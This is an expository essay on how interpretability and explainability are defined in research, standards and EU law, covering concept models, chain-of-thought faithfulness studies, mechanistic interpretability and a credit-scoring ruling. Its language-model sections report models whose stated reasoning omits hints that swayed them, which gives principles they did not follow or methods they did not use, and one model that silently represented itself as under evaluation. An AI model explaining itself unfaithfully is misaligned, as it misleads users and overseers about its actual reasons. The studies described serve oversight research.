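A model that converts pixels into concepts such as "one" and "red" before it answers takes less work to check, provided the concepts keep all the information that matters for the task and the model computes its answer only from them. Two images with the same concepts then get the same output, so a single check covers both. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations, so there are at most 1,024 cases to check, however many pixels the images contain.

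Dividing the decision into steps reduces the number further. A table for nine concepts needs 512 rows. If three steps each use three of the concepts and a fourth step combines their results, each step needs a table of eight rows, so 32 rows describe the whole decision. This is the formal counterpart of the familiar advice to build models out of small parts that each depend on few things.

Part of the difficulty has moved to the step that turns pixels into concepts. A neural network usually performs this step, and someone still has to establish that it detects "red" when the image is red. Matching answers don't guarantee this. Barbiero and colleagues describe a model whose concept labelled *unum*, Latin for "one", is active for zeros, while *nulla* is active for ones. If the translation swaps the two back, every answer about evenness is correct, but a Latin speaker who read the labels directly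 would misunderstand which digit each concept detects.

The equation also implies, as Barbiero and colleagues point out, that a surrogate needs two matches, one between the original model and the surrogate and another between the surrogate and the user. Suppose an applicant can work out the answer of the bank's decision tree for 95% of applications, and the tree agrees with the network on 90%. Her errors and the tree's could fall on different applications, so she can be sure of matching the network on only 85%. Here, how well she can predict the network depends on both the tree's accuracy and her understanding of the tree. But accuracy in this sense is only agreement between outputs, which doesn't guarantee that the tree reaches its answers for the same reasons as the network.

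### From one condition to several

Barbiero and colleagues soon stopped treating the match as a complete definition. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) calls a user's ability to predict the output "essential (but not enough)" and makes it one of four conditions. The model should also keep only the input information its task needs, use concepts with the same meaning as the user's, and belong to a family of functions the user can reason about.

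They explain the last condition with a model built around this expression:

*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂

The model takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A student who can reason only with weighted sums can't reproduce this. If turning on either input alone raises a weighted sum, turning on both raises it even more, but the model's result returns to 0. A researcher who can also use functions with a bend in them can reproduce all four cases with *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2 max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1). The model is therefore interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

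The verdict depends on describing the student as someone who thinks only in weighted sums, whereas a real student could quickly memorise the four cases. Barbiero and colleagues take such descriptions as given and offer no way to find out which functions an actual person can reason about.

A second paper, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), *The Standard Interpretable Model*, makes these descriptions the starting point. A designer first states premises about the user, then derives conditions that a model must meet. For a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time to think, the paper proposes three:

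- **Shared concepts.** If the user thinks an object is round, the model should too.
- **Dependence on those concepts.** If a model calls something an apple because it is small and round, changing the background of the picture shouldn't change the answer.
- **Manageable combinations.** A rule with a thousand conditions may be perfectly well defined, but nobody can use it.

The list no longer includes matching outputs. Predicting what the model will do is now one of the things a user might want to do with it, and the premises are supposed to make that possible.

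The paper turns each premise into a condition that researchers can measure. For shared concepts, the model's scores must move in the same direction as the user's, though they need not be equal. Enlarging an apple, for example, should raise its score for size. Barbiero and colleagues tested this condition on three models that process both images and text. They made copies of a picture of a handwritten digit, each redder than the last, and compared how the models ranked them. The models' rankings differed from one another in most cases and deviated considerably from the true order. Two of the models, Moondream2 and Qwen2, could change their answer when two pictures swapped places.

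Moondream2 made the most errors, but its internal representations of the images contained enough information to rank them by redness. Barbiero and colleagues ranked them perfectly, without any retraining, by matching each image to the nearest of a set of examples already sorted by redness. This is encouraging for repairing such models. It also means that a developer who labels a concept "red" based on a model's output has not yet shown that the model's use of the word matches the user's.

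The paper's boldest claim is that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. Concepts usually miss some useful information, so Barbiero and colleagues add a second component, called a residual, that can use it. They train the residual so that it can't affect what the concept part learns, and anyone can switch it off. But with the residual on, the output depends on things outside the shared vocabulary, so by the paper's second premise only the concept part qualifies as interpretable. In their tests on small language models, the concept part alone was far worse at predicting text. Its perplexity, a measure of error, was in the same range as that of a model built only from concepts, whose perplexity was more than ten times an ordinary model's. The design usefully separates the two parts and makes the trade-off visible, but does not remove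 the trade-off.

### Whether it is too easy to qualify

In 2025 Barbiero and colleagues remarked that "in principle, any function is interpretable", given a suitable translation and a suitable user. In the extreme case, the user is a second copy of the same neural network, which matches the first on every input and needs no translation. This example is more than a technicality, because their 2026 work explicitly allows the "target entity" to be another AI system.

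Köhl and colleagues' definition has the same weakness, because almost any system is explainable to somebody with respect to some aspect. A bank could truthfully call its system explainable by naming its own engineers as the target group, or by choosing an aspect so trivial that everyone understands it.

Barbiero and colleagues' first answer was that interpretability is relative to the user, so a function that is interpretable in principle may still not be easy for everyone to understand. That is correct, but it helps only if the person making the claim doesn't also choose the user. A relational definition does make that choice visible. "Our model is explainable" sounds like a promise to customers, whereas a rejected applicant who reads "our model is explainable to our engineers" can see that the claim covers only engineers and object to that.

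The 2026 papers give a better answer by restricting what the user can be. The function *h* must come from the family of functions that the person can reason with, which for a human excludes a copy of the network. Barbiero and colleagues also use this approach to respond to the textbook author Murphy, who wrote in 2023 that interpretability has no universal mathematical definition and never will. They argue that a mathematical definition can be universal as long as it includes the user as a variable.

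Barbiero and colleagues compare this to geometry, where changing Euclid's postulates produces a different but equally consistent system. The comparison is a good one, but it also shows that consistency isn't enough. People have to take measurements to find out which geometry describes physical space, and they have to do the same to find out which premises describe a loan applicant.

The paper partly accepts this. It says that once someone has fixed the premises, a model's degree of interpretability is a formal property that researchers can evaluate without a user study. Choosing the premises and deciding how to present the model's behaviour depend on people and call for studies with them. Doshi-Velez and Kim made a similar division, but they allowed formal measures only when human evidence supported them. The paper does not yet provide such evidence. The experiments in its main text measure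 models, and none has people predict or correct a model that satisfies the three premises.

### Whether matching answers reveals causes

Miller's definition is about understanding the cause of a decision. People can predict decisions without that understanding, as the broker did when he predicted a bank's decisions from whether people rented their homes. Barbiero and colleagues credit Miller with a definition based on predicting results in the introduction to their 2025 paper, but they quote the correct definition and reply to it in an appendix.

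Their reply uses the Markov blanket of an output, a set of variables that, once known, make every other variable useless for predicting that output. In a model that computes its output only from concepts and parameters, the blanket consists of exactly those concepts and parameters, which are also the output's direct causes. A user whose outputs match the model's for all possible values of these variables therefore understands how the causes relate to the output.

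This is more convincing than it first appears when the match is complete. Someone who can predict the output for every possible input can also say which changes to the input would have changed the output, which is the counterfactual test for a cause. The broker could not do this because the applications she had seen didn't include every combination of inputs.

But for a large model, anyone can check only for a partial match, and a wrong theory can pass that check. The argument also assumes that the model computes with the concepts. That is true by construction if a designer builds the model around them, but concepts attached to a finished network may only be correlated with what the network uses, as income was with postcodes in the lender's case.

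The blanket may also give users more than they want, because it contains all the direct causes and people who ask why something happened usually want one or two. Barbiero and colleagues suggest that an explanation selects part of the model's table. In the example with digits, fixing "not a one" leaves two rows that both have the answer "even", so the colour makes no difference, whereas fixing "not red" leaves one even row and one that isn't, so the answer is still undetermined. This is a good way to find the feature that mattered, but it does not show which feature to mention when several are sufficient. For Miller, that depends on what the person expected instead. The aspect in Köhl and colleagues' definition would be a natural place to record that expectation.

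Sokol and Flach make a more basic objection, that reproducing a transparent process does not imply understanding it. They refer to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone answers questions in Chinese by following rules for handling the symbols, without understanding a word. A user could likewise work through a model's arithmetic and get every answer right without understanding the model. By January 2026 Barbiero and colleagues had accepted much of this. They wrote that checking the match does not mean users understand the model's internal behaviour, and partly for that reason they added the condition about functions the user can reason with.

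Even a user who met all their conditions would know only the causes inside the model. A doctor who could predict the pneumonia model's output for every possible patient would still not know that asthma looked protective because patients with asthma received aggressive treatment.

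## What the definitions say about language models

A language model is a neural network that generates text, so it can produce an explanation of its answer as easily as the answer itself. A user who finds the explanation too technical can ask for a simpler one. Language models therefore come much closer than earlier neural networks to explaining themselves "in understandable terms to a human", as Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition requires. It is less certain that they meet Kulesza and colleagues' definition, which requires the explanation to give the system's actual reasons, a property that language model researchers call faithfulness.

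Some older programs could show part of the calculation behind an answer. MYCIN printed the rule it had applied, and EluciDebug displayed numbers from its equation. A language model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, and nothing ensures that the explanation matches the calculation behind the answer. Many recent models, called reasoning models, write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before they answer. The model continues from these steps, so they can affect the answer, and there is more reason to trust them than an explanation requested afterwards. But they can leave out whatever decided the answer.

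### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers usually don't know a model's true reasons, so one way to test faithfulness is to plant a reason. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. They used six kinds of hint, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). If a model switched to the hinted answer, they assumed the hint had influenced it and checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so readers can't treat length as a sign of faithfulness.

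An explanation that leaves out a hint that influenced the answer can be unsound as well as incomplete. Suppose a model changes its answer to a chemistry question because of a hint, then writes a paragraph of chemistry that leads to the new answer. The explanation is unsound because it gives the chemistry as the reason for the change, when the reason was the hint.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose developers have published the trained parameters. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each kind of hint, always pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of the cases that Young scored, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rates for individual models ran from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relation to size. They also varied with the hint:

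| Hint | Reasoning that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

Young excluded a sixth hint, which only changed the order of the options, from this comparison because it produced few cases. The two hints that apply social pressure have the lowest rates. Young also cites work by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model's reasoning can therefore be faithful about one kind of influence but not another, a difference that a single percentage does not show.

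The percentages also depend on what counts as acknowledgement. Young mainly used another language model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method accepted any reasoning that contained certain phrases, such as a reference to what the professor believed, and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models. For the professor hint, the first method put acknowledgement at 53.9% and the second at 97.3%. Apparently, most of the reasoning mentioned the professor, but much of it did not present the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. The stricter count fits Kulesza and colleagues' definition better, because that definition requires the reason.

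For the same reason, Young's results don't show that models have become more faithful since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in the earlier one, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, and the model may have changed.

A user who sees only the final answer is much less likely to learn about the hint. In a rough keyword count, the reasoning referred to the hint in about 87.5% of cases, compared with 28.6% for the answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possibility is that a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning, whatever it contains.

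*CRoS* (2026) uses a stricter version of the test. It includes only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, so a switch to the wrong answer is less likely to be the model's own mistake. The questions are also open-ended, because a model choosing from four options might reach the hinted answer by chance.

Other researchers look for the hint's influence inside the model. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes work by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who trained probes (simple programs that read a network's internal activity) to predict whether a model would use the hint. Probes applied before the model wrote any reasoning did as well as a language model that read the finished reasoning, and probes applied afterwards did better. The written reasoning therefore left out some information about the hint that was present in the network. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026)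 mentions another study with probes, in which models settled on an answer early but kept generating reasoning as if they had not.

### Predicting a model from its explanation

A more basic limit of hint tests is that better models fall for hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to score. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this the "vanishing signal problem" in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They quote Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5: "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

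Their alternative starts from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. For example, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains its decision. A second language model, the predictor, then sees a patient who differs in one or two features and predicts the first model's decision, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

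(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the score is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%, which means the explanations have removed 30% of its errors.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. The scores ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so every model's explanations helped on average. But between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should carry straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry straight on, and explained that the numbers were equal and it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so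 the principle could not have decided both cases.

This is called a test of faithfulness, but it closely resembles the simulation tests that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed, with language models in place of people. A false explanation can still pass it by leading to the right predictions. Mayne and colleagues also tried replacing each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the score fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and for the other families it fell by even less. The unrelated model had no access to the first model's workings, so about nine-tenths of the benefit was available without it. Mayne and colleagues emphasise the remaining tenth, which they attribute to self-knowledge. It appears in all five families, but it is a small part of the case for trusting these explanations.

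The results also can't be carried over to human readers, because GPT-4's explanations barely improved the predictions of Hong and Roth's volunteers. The explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the next question. Hong and Roth do not claim that the explanations were faithful.

Developers have not agreed on a better measure. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind does not systematically include such results in its safety reports.

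### How a model added 36 and 59

Researchers can also look for a model's actual method and compare it with the one the model describes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

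Inside the network, they found two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92. They found the same components when they traced the answer in the conversation about the method, so the model had not switched to carrying when asked about it.

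Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. A model learns to explain by imitating the explanations in its training text, but it learns to add by a separate process that produces whatever internal steps lead to correct answers, so there is no reason to expect its explanations to match those steps.

This explanation is easy to understand and would do very well in forward simulation. Carrying gives the same answers as the model whenever the model is right, so anyone who believed the explanation would predict all of those sums. But it fails Kulesza and colleagues' test, and someone who believed it would misunderstand the cause of the answer in Miller's sense.

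An explanation could also be accurate by luck. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer (the usual design for language models) because its developers trained it to, without inspecting itself. For a report to count as introspection, the paper therefore also requires that the model recognise its internal state before describing it and not simply infer the state from its own earlier output. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses the same definition, which also requires that changing the internal state would change the report. Its experiments altered a model's internal activity at different positions and found components that affected whether the model reported a change and where it said the change was. This is evidence that some reports depend on what happens inside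 the network, but reporting a disturbance is much simpler than giving the reasons for a decision.

Training might improve such reports. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether models can learn to describe their internal mechanisms, and whether they do this better than other models trained to explain them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models have this advantage in this kind of work but attributes it to how they are built, since a model already works with its own internal representations, while another model has to learn to translate them. Under Kulesza and colleagues' definition, the reason for the advantage doesn't matter as long as someone can check that the report is accurate.

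### Mechanistic interpretability as the system-centred approach

Lindsey and colleagues could check Claude's account of its addition only because they had another way to study the calculation. Researchers in their field, mechanistic interpretability, try to explain a network's outputs by the computations inside it. Anthropic says one of its aims is to find cases where a model's stated reasoning differs from what the model is doing. This approach is system-centred because it tests an explanation against the network rather than against anyone's understanding.

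The method used on Claude 3.5 Haiku starts with a replacement model, which imitates most of the original but uses 30 million components called features. Many features are active only for a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers draw a graph of how the active features affect one another, remove the features that matter little and group related ones by hand. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph showed that features for Dallas had activated features for Texas, which combined with those for "capital" to produce the answer. A more direct route from Dallas to Austin operated at the same time.

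The replacement model is a surrogate, so its graph might describe steps that the original model does not take. Lindsey and colleagues treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing the original model's internal activity. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". An explanation passes this kind of test if the interventions have the effects it predicts. Passing is much stronger evidence than matching outputs, which is all the bank could offer for its decision tree. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that the set-up guarantees some of the predicted effects inside the network, so they give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

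Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In Kulesza and colleagues' terms, explanations like these may be fairly sound but are far from complete.

Few people can read the results directly. Lindsey and colleagues say that their interface for exploring the graphs takes some time to learn, and the simplified diagrams they offer lose further detail. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), written for a general audience, states that the outputs of such tools "don't speak for themselves". Under Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, the graphs make the model partly interpretable to trained researchers, but they would help a rejected applicant hardly more than a printout of the weights would.

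### What philosophers of science ask for

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, think this is a reasonable division of labour. They distinguish explanations for non-specialists from explanations for theorists, and place mechanistic interpretability in the second group. It should therefore meet the standards of a science. Philosophers of science say that a mechanistic explanation must do more than describe a regularity, such as "The model adds two-digit numbers correctly". It must identify the parts of a system and show how their organised activities produce that regularity. The account of the two parallel calculations explains how the model's correct addition arises and suggests what to change to make the model fail.

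Williams and colleagues criticise the assumption that a network has one true set of parts. When researchers change the settings they use to extract features, one feature often splits into several narrower ones, and they tend to take this as a sign that they haven't yet found the right set. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study organs, cells and molecules without calling only one of these levels real. They would judge a division of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and different purposes may require different divisions.

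This complicates Kulesza and colleagues' definition, because "the learning system's reasons" no longer refers to a single list that an explanation must match. An account of Claude's addition in terms of features and one in terms of individual neurons could both be accurate. But not every account is acceptable. Lindsey and colleagues found no evidence that the model carried a 1, and describing the two calculations at a different level would not turn them into the school method.

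Williams and colleagues also ask for more attention to behaviour. A mechanism has to explain something a network does, so studying its inner workings involves studying its behaviour, though researchers often contrast the two. Careful tests of unusual cases and breakdowns can show what needs explaining and rule out some possible mechanisms. With addition, a researcher could look at the sums that the model gets wrong. A forgotten carry and a poor estimate would probably produce different errors, so the pattern of errors would be evidence about the model's method even before anyone looked inside it.

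They also point out that the word "feature" can mean either something in the network or something in the world. Philosophers call the first a vehicle and the second its content. The pattern of activity that Lindsey and colleagues replaced is a vehicle, and Texas is its content. Showing that the pattern affects the answer does not establish exactly what the pattern represents, so an explanation with the wrong label could predict the result of an intervention and still misinform the reader about what the pattern means.

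Researchers still disagree about which parts of a network to study. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that they should return to the network's own neurons. Many had turned to replacement features because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata blames this largely on flaws in an early image model and on weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the model's design, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the broader claim as a working hypothesis. If it holds for language models, researchers would have less need for a surrogate, but there would still be far too many neurons for anyone to read a full account of the network.

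### From mechanisms to sentences

Two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain fully how models work. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could address directly. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had long aimed to break networks down into interpretable parts and explain how these produce behaviour. It now prioritises work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

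One of Lindsey's reasons is that written reasoning is becoming less useful. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. People can learn less from a model's reasoning when it writes less of it down, even if everything it writes is accurate. Investigators who want to know why a model did something unwanted also need evidence about what was happening inside it at the time.

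According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one method, which uses two copies of the language model. The first learns to turn a list of numbers from inside the model into a description in words, and the second learns to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. The researchers train both copies together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, such descriptions indicated that it sometimes represented itself as being under evaluation without saying so in its output. The researchers supported this finding with independent methods.

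This makes evidence from inside the network readable by people who could not follow a graph of features. But it brings back the problem of faithfulness, because the reader again depends on sentences from a language model. In the game-playing program that Lipton discussed, a second model learned to imitate human explanations. This method has one advantage over that program, which is that its training rewards descriptions that carry information about the network's activity. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being readable or faithful. A description might help the second copy reconstruct the numbers and still mislead a person. Anthropic already uses tools of this kind to monitor its models, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

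### Explanation as a conversation

Been Kim, who wrote the 2017 definition with Doshi-Velez, has proposed a more human-centred approach. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "inspective" methods, which look inside the model, with "agentic" ones, in which the model helps people understand it through conversation. They argue that the model should take the initiative, keep track of what the user knows and adapt over several exchanges, as a good teacher does. The user in turn forms a better mental model of the machine. For example, a user who wants to know just enough about string theory for casual conversation shouldn't have to repeat this every time.

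This is much like Miller's view that explanation is social and depends on what the listener already believes. But Miller's definition concerns the cause of one decision, whereas Kim and colleagues want people to build a general understanding of the model. They value this understanding for its own sake, as well as for tasks such as debugging, because they worry that people will otherwise fall behind increasingly capable systems.

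Sometimes people will lack the concepts they need to understand a model. Kim and colleagues cite a method that adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary, such as a word for what the model treats as a "good" answer, which may differ from what people mean by "good". They also imagine a chess program that has found a strategy with no human name. The program could call the strategy "super_chess_37", set puzzles about it and adjust them to what the player found difficult. A full explanation can overwhelm a reader, and Kulesza and colleagues dealt with this by simplifying the model. Teaching new words is another solution, because a reader who has learned the concept can follow a shorter explanation that is just as accurate.

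Kim and colleagues would test whether someone has learned a concept by asking them to apply it. If *x* is an input and *y* an output, the model's concept is a function

*f*(*x*, *y*) = *c*

where *c* might be the model's rating of an answer. The person predicts *c* for new examples, and researchers compare the predictions with the model's own ratings. Suppose the model tells a user that it prefers flowery language. If that is false, her predictions should suffer, however clear the conversation was. So the proposal does include a check against the system, though only on what the model does and not on how it does it. Where nobody can look up the model's rating, Kim and colleagues would measure success at a task, such as whether a chess player's results improve.

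The main objection is that a helpful conversation can still be inaccurate. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) argues that a model's fluent account of its reasons may not reflect the computation that produced its output, and that the model may introduce new errors when describing its own limitations. The explanation also depends on what the user asks, which makes it hard to reproduce or compare.

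Kim and colleagues accept that models often don't know why they behave as they do, and compare them to native speakers who can form correct sentences but can't state the rules of grammar. They suggest that the person and the model can find out together. The person acts like a friend who asks useful questions, such as what the model would do with a different input, and both gradually arrive at a better account. The model could write a summary at the end for people to check, share and criticise.

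This reply works best for claims about behaviour, which the user can check by running the model on the new input. It works less well for claims about mechanisms. Someone could ask Claude 3.5 Haiku dozens of sums, and the explanation about carrying would fit every correct answer. Kim and colleagues accept that conversation may miss important behaviour, and they recommend inspective methods for high-stakes uses, especially if a model might be deceptive.

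They also suggest combining the two approaches in "open-model surgery". Researchers would talk to a model while changing its internal activity, as surgeons talk to a patient during brain surgery. They would compare the model's explanations with the effects they observed. In the addition example, they could suppress the features that estimate the size of the sum and ask the model what had changed. If it still described carrying the 1, they would have direct evidence that its explanation did not depend on the calculation. Kim and colleagues propose this as future research and do not report having tried it.

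## What standards and laws require

A researcher can choose and state a definition, but a lender that has to explain why it refused a loan must meet whatever definition the relevant standard or law contains. These official definitions differ almost as much as those in research papers.

### NIST's four principles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is not a regulator, but it develops the measurements and standards that others use. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposed its principles for systems that have to be explainable:

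1. Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
2. Meaningful: the people who are supposed to use the explanation understand it.
3. Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, or the system's process.
4. Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

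Even a false or unreadable explanation satisfies the first principle. The second and third require explanations to be meaningful and accurate, and a system can meet either requirement without the other. The bank's printout of every weight in its network is accurate, but it isn't meaningful to the people who receive it. The short tree that imitates the network is easy to understand but doesn't accurately describe how the network reaches its decisions.

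NIST's "explanation accuracy" principle is close to what Kulesza and colleagues call soundness. Its "meaningful" principle is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's "understandable terms", but NIST specifies the intended audience, while Doshi-Velez and Kim refer only to "a human". No principle exactly matches Miller's definition. An accurate account of the system's general process can satisfy "explanation accuracy", but an applicant might understand all of it without learning why the bank refused her.

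The fourth principle has no counterpart in the three definitions. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a bird-identification program that receives a picture of an apple and should report that it found no bird. A lender's program might likewise return no score for someone who has just arrived from abroad if its training data included nobody like her.

NIST distinguishes the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision. A bank can wrongly refuse a reliable borrower and still correctly describe how it reached that decision. NIST also allows the level of detail to vary, as when a neuroscientist explains a finding differently to a colleague, a student and a friend. The simplest version leaves out a lot, but NIST does not consider it inaccurate for that reason alone.

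### Mechanism and meaning

Broniatowski, one of the seven authors, had already defined the two disputed words in a separate NIST report, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Broniatowski argues that an explanation accurately describes the mechanism that produced an output, while an interpretation tells users what the output means for their own goals. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, for example, the explanation might be that the car's software detected an irregular flow of fuel, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

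NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, draws much the same distinction. It defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of the system's output in the context of its designed purpose.

Readers who know "interpretability" from Miller, who uses it to mean how well a person can understand the cause of a decision, could misread NIST's definition. In NIST's sense, a driver can interpret a warning light by knowing what it means, without knowing what caused it. A company that calls its system interpretable in this sense is therefore not claiming that anyone can understand the system's reasons.

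The distinction also does not fit credit decisions well. Broniatowski considers explanations better suited to technical staff, who can use them to find faults. But an applicant who is refused credit already knows what the refusal means for her, and wants to know how the system reached it, in words she can follow.

The American credit rule Regulation B, quoted by Broniatowski, requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal and to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This is a system-centred test, since the quoted rule does not mention whether the applicant understands the answer. However, it limits the answer to the principal reasons, which is consistent with Miller's finding that people expect one or two causes rather than all of them.

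The international vocabulary standard for AI, ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), defines explainability as the property of an AI system to express the important factors influencing its results in a way that humans can understand. This leans towards a human-centred definition because it explicitly requires that people can understand the explanation. It only implies that the explanation must be accurate, by referring to factors that influence the results.

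### A refused phone contract

The most detailed legal answer comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy.

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Under Article 15, people subject to certain automated decisions can request "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to provide this information. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to disclose more than it already had.

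The agency had disclosed a score and a statement that it had given certain social and demographic data about CK "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court found this insufficient. The agency added nothing, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, concluded that it had done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna court noticed that the score the agency had sent her indicated very good credit. If that was right, she had received an explanation that was easy to read but contradicted the decision made about her.

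The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful" requires. EU laws are equally valid in all the EU's official languages, but the translations of this word differ. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful", the Romanian one means "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish ones stress importance. The English and German words can refer either to how intelligible the information is or to its value. The Court of Justice treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to satisfy all of them.

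The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. The explanation had to be accurate about what was "actually applied" and written so that she could understand it. The credit agency therefore had to explain how it had reached the result that led to her being refused the contract, including why that result differed from the score it had sent her.

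The Court of Justice also held that a company cannot meet this duty merely by sending a complex mathematical formula or describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The explanation must be intelligible because the GDPR gives people the right to contest such decisions and express their point of view, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons. A company must explain its system even if the system is complicated.

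In Kulesza and colleagues' terms, the ruling requires explanations to be sound and not overwhelming, but it is less strict about completeness. A company must provide all the relevant information about the procedure but may leave out the rest.

Under the judgment, the explanation must let people understand which of their personal data the company used. A bare list of data would meet this requirement without showing what made the difference to the result. The Court of Justice adds that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. Such a statement comes close to Miller's definition, because it identifies a cause by what would have happened without it, but the Court does not require one.

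### What a lender would have to write

An invented loan application shows what the ruling means in practice. A lender's program estimates the risk that an applicant will default, using her late payments in the past two years (*L*), the percentage of her income that goes on debts (*D*) and the number of months she has lived at her address (*M*):

*z* = −3 + 0.6*L* + 0.02*D* − 0.01*M*

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*)

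The program automatically refuses anyone with a risk of 15% or more. This applicant has two late payments, spends 30% of her income on debts and moved in ten months ago. So *z* is −3 + 1.2 + 0.6 − 0.1 = −1.3, which gives a risk of about 21%.

The lender could truthfully tell the applicant that her credit standing was too low, but that leaves out the procedure and the data. It could send her the two equations, which are accurate and complete, but most applicants couldn't use them. Or it could write that it gave all her data equal weight, which she would understand but which is false.

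A better letter would start with the three facts about her and explain that the program compares them with the records of past borrowers. It would give her estimated risk and the lender's limit. Then it would tell her what would have changed the decision:

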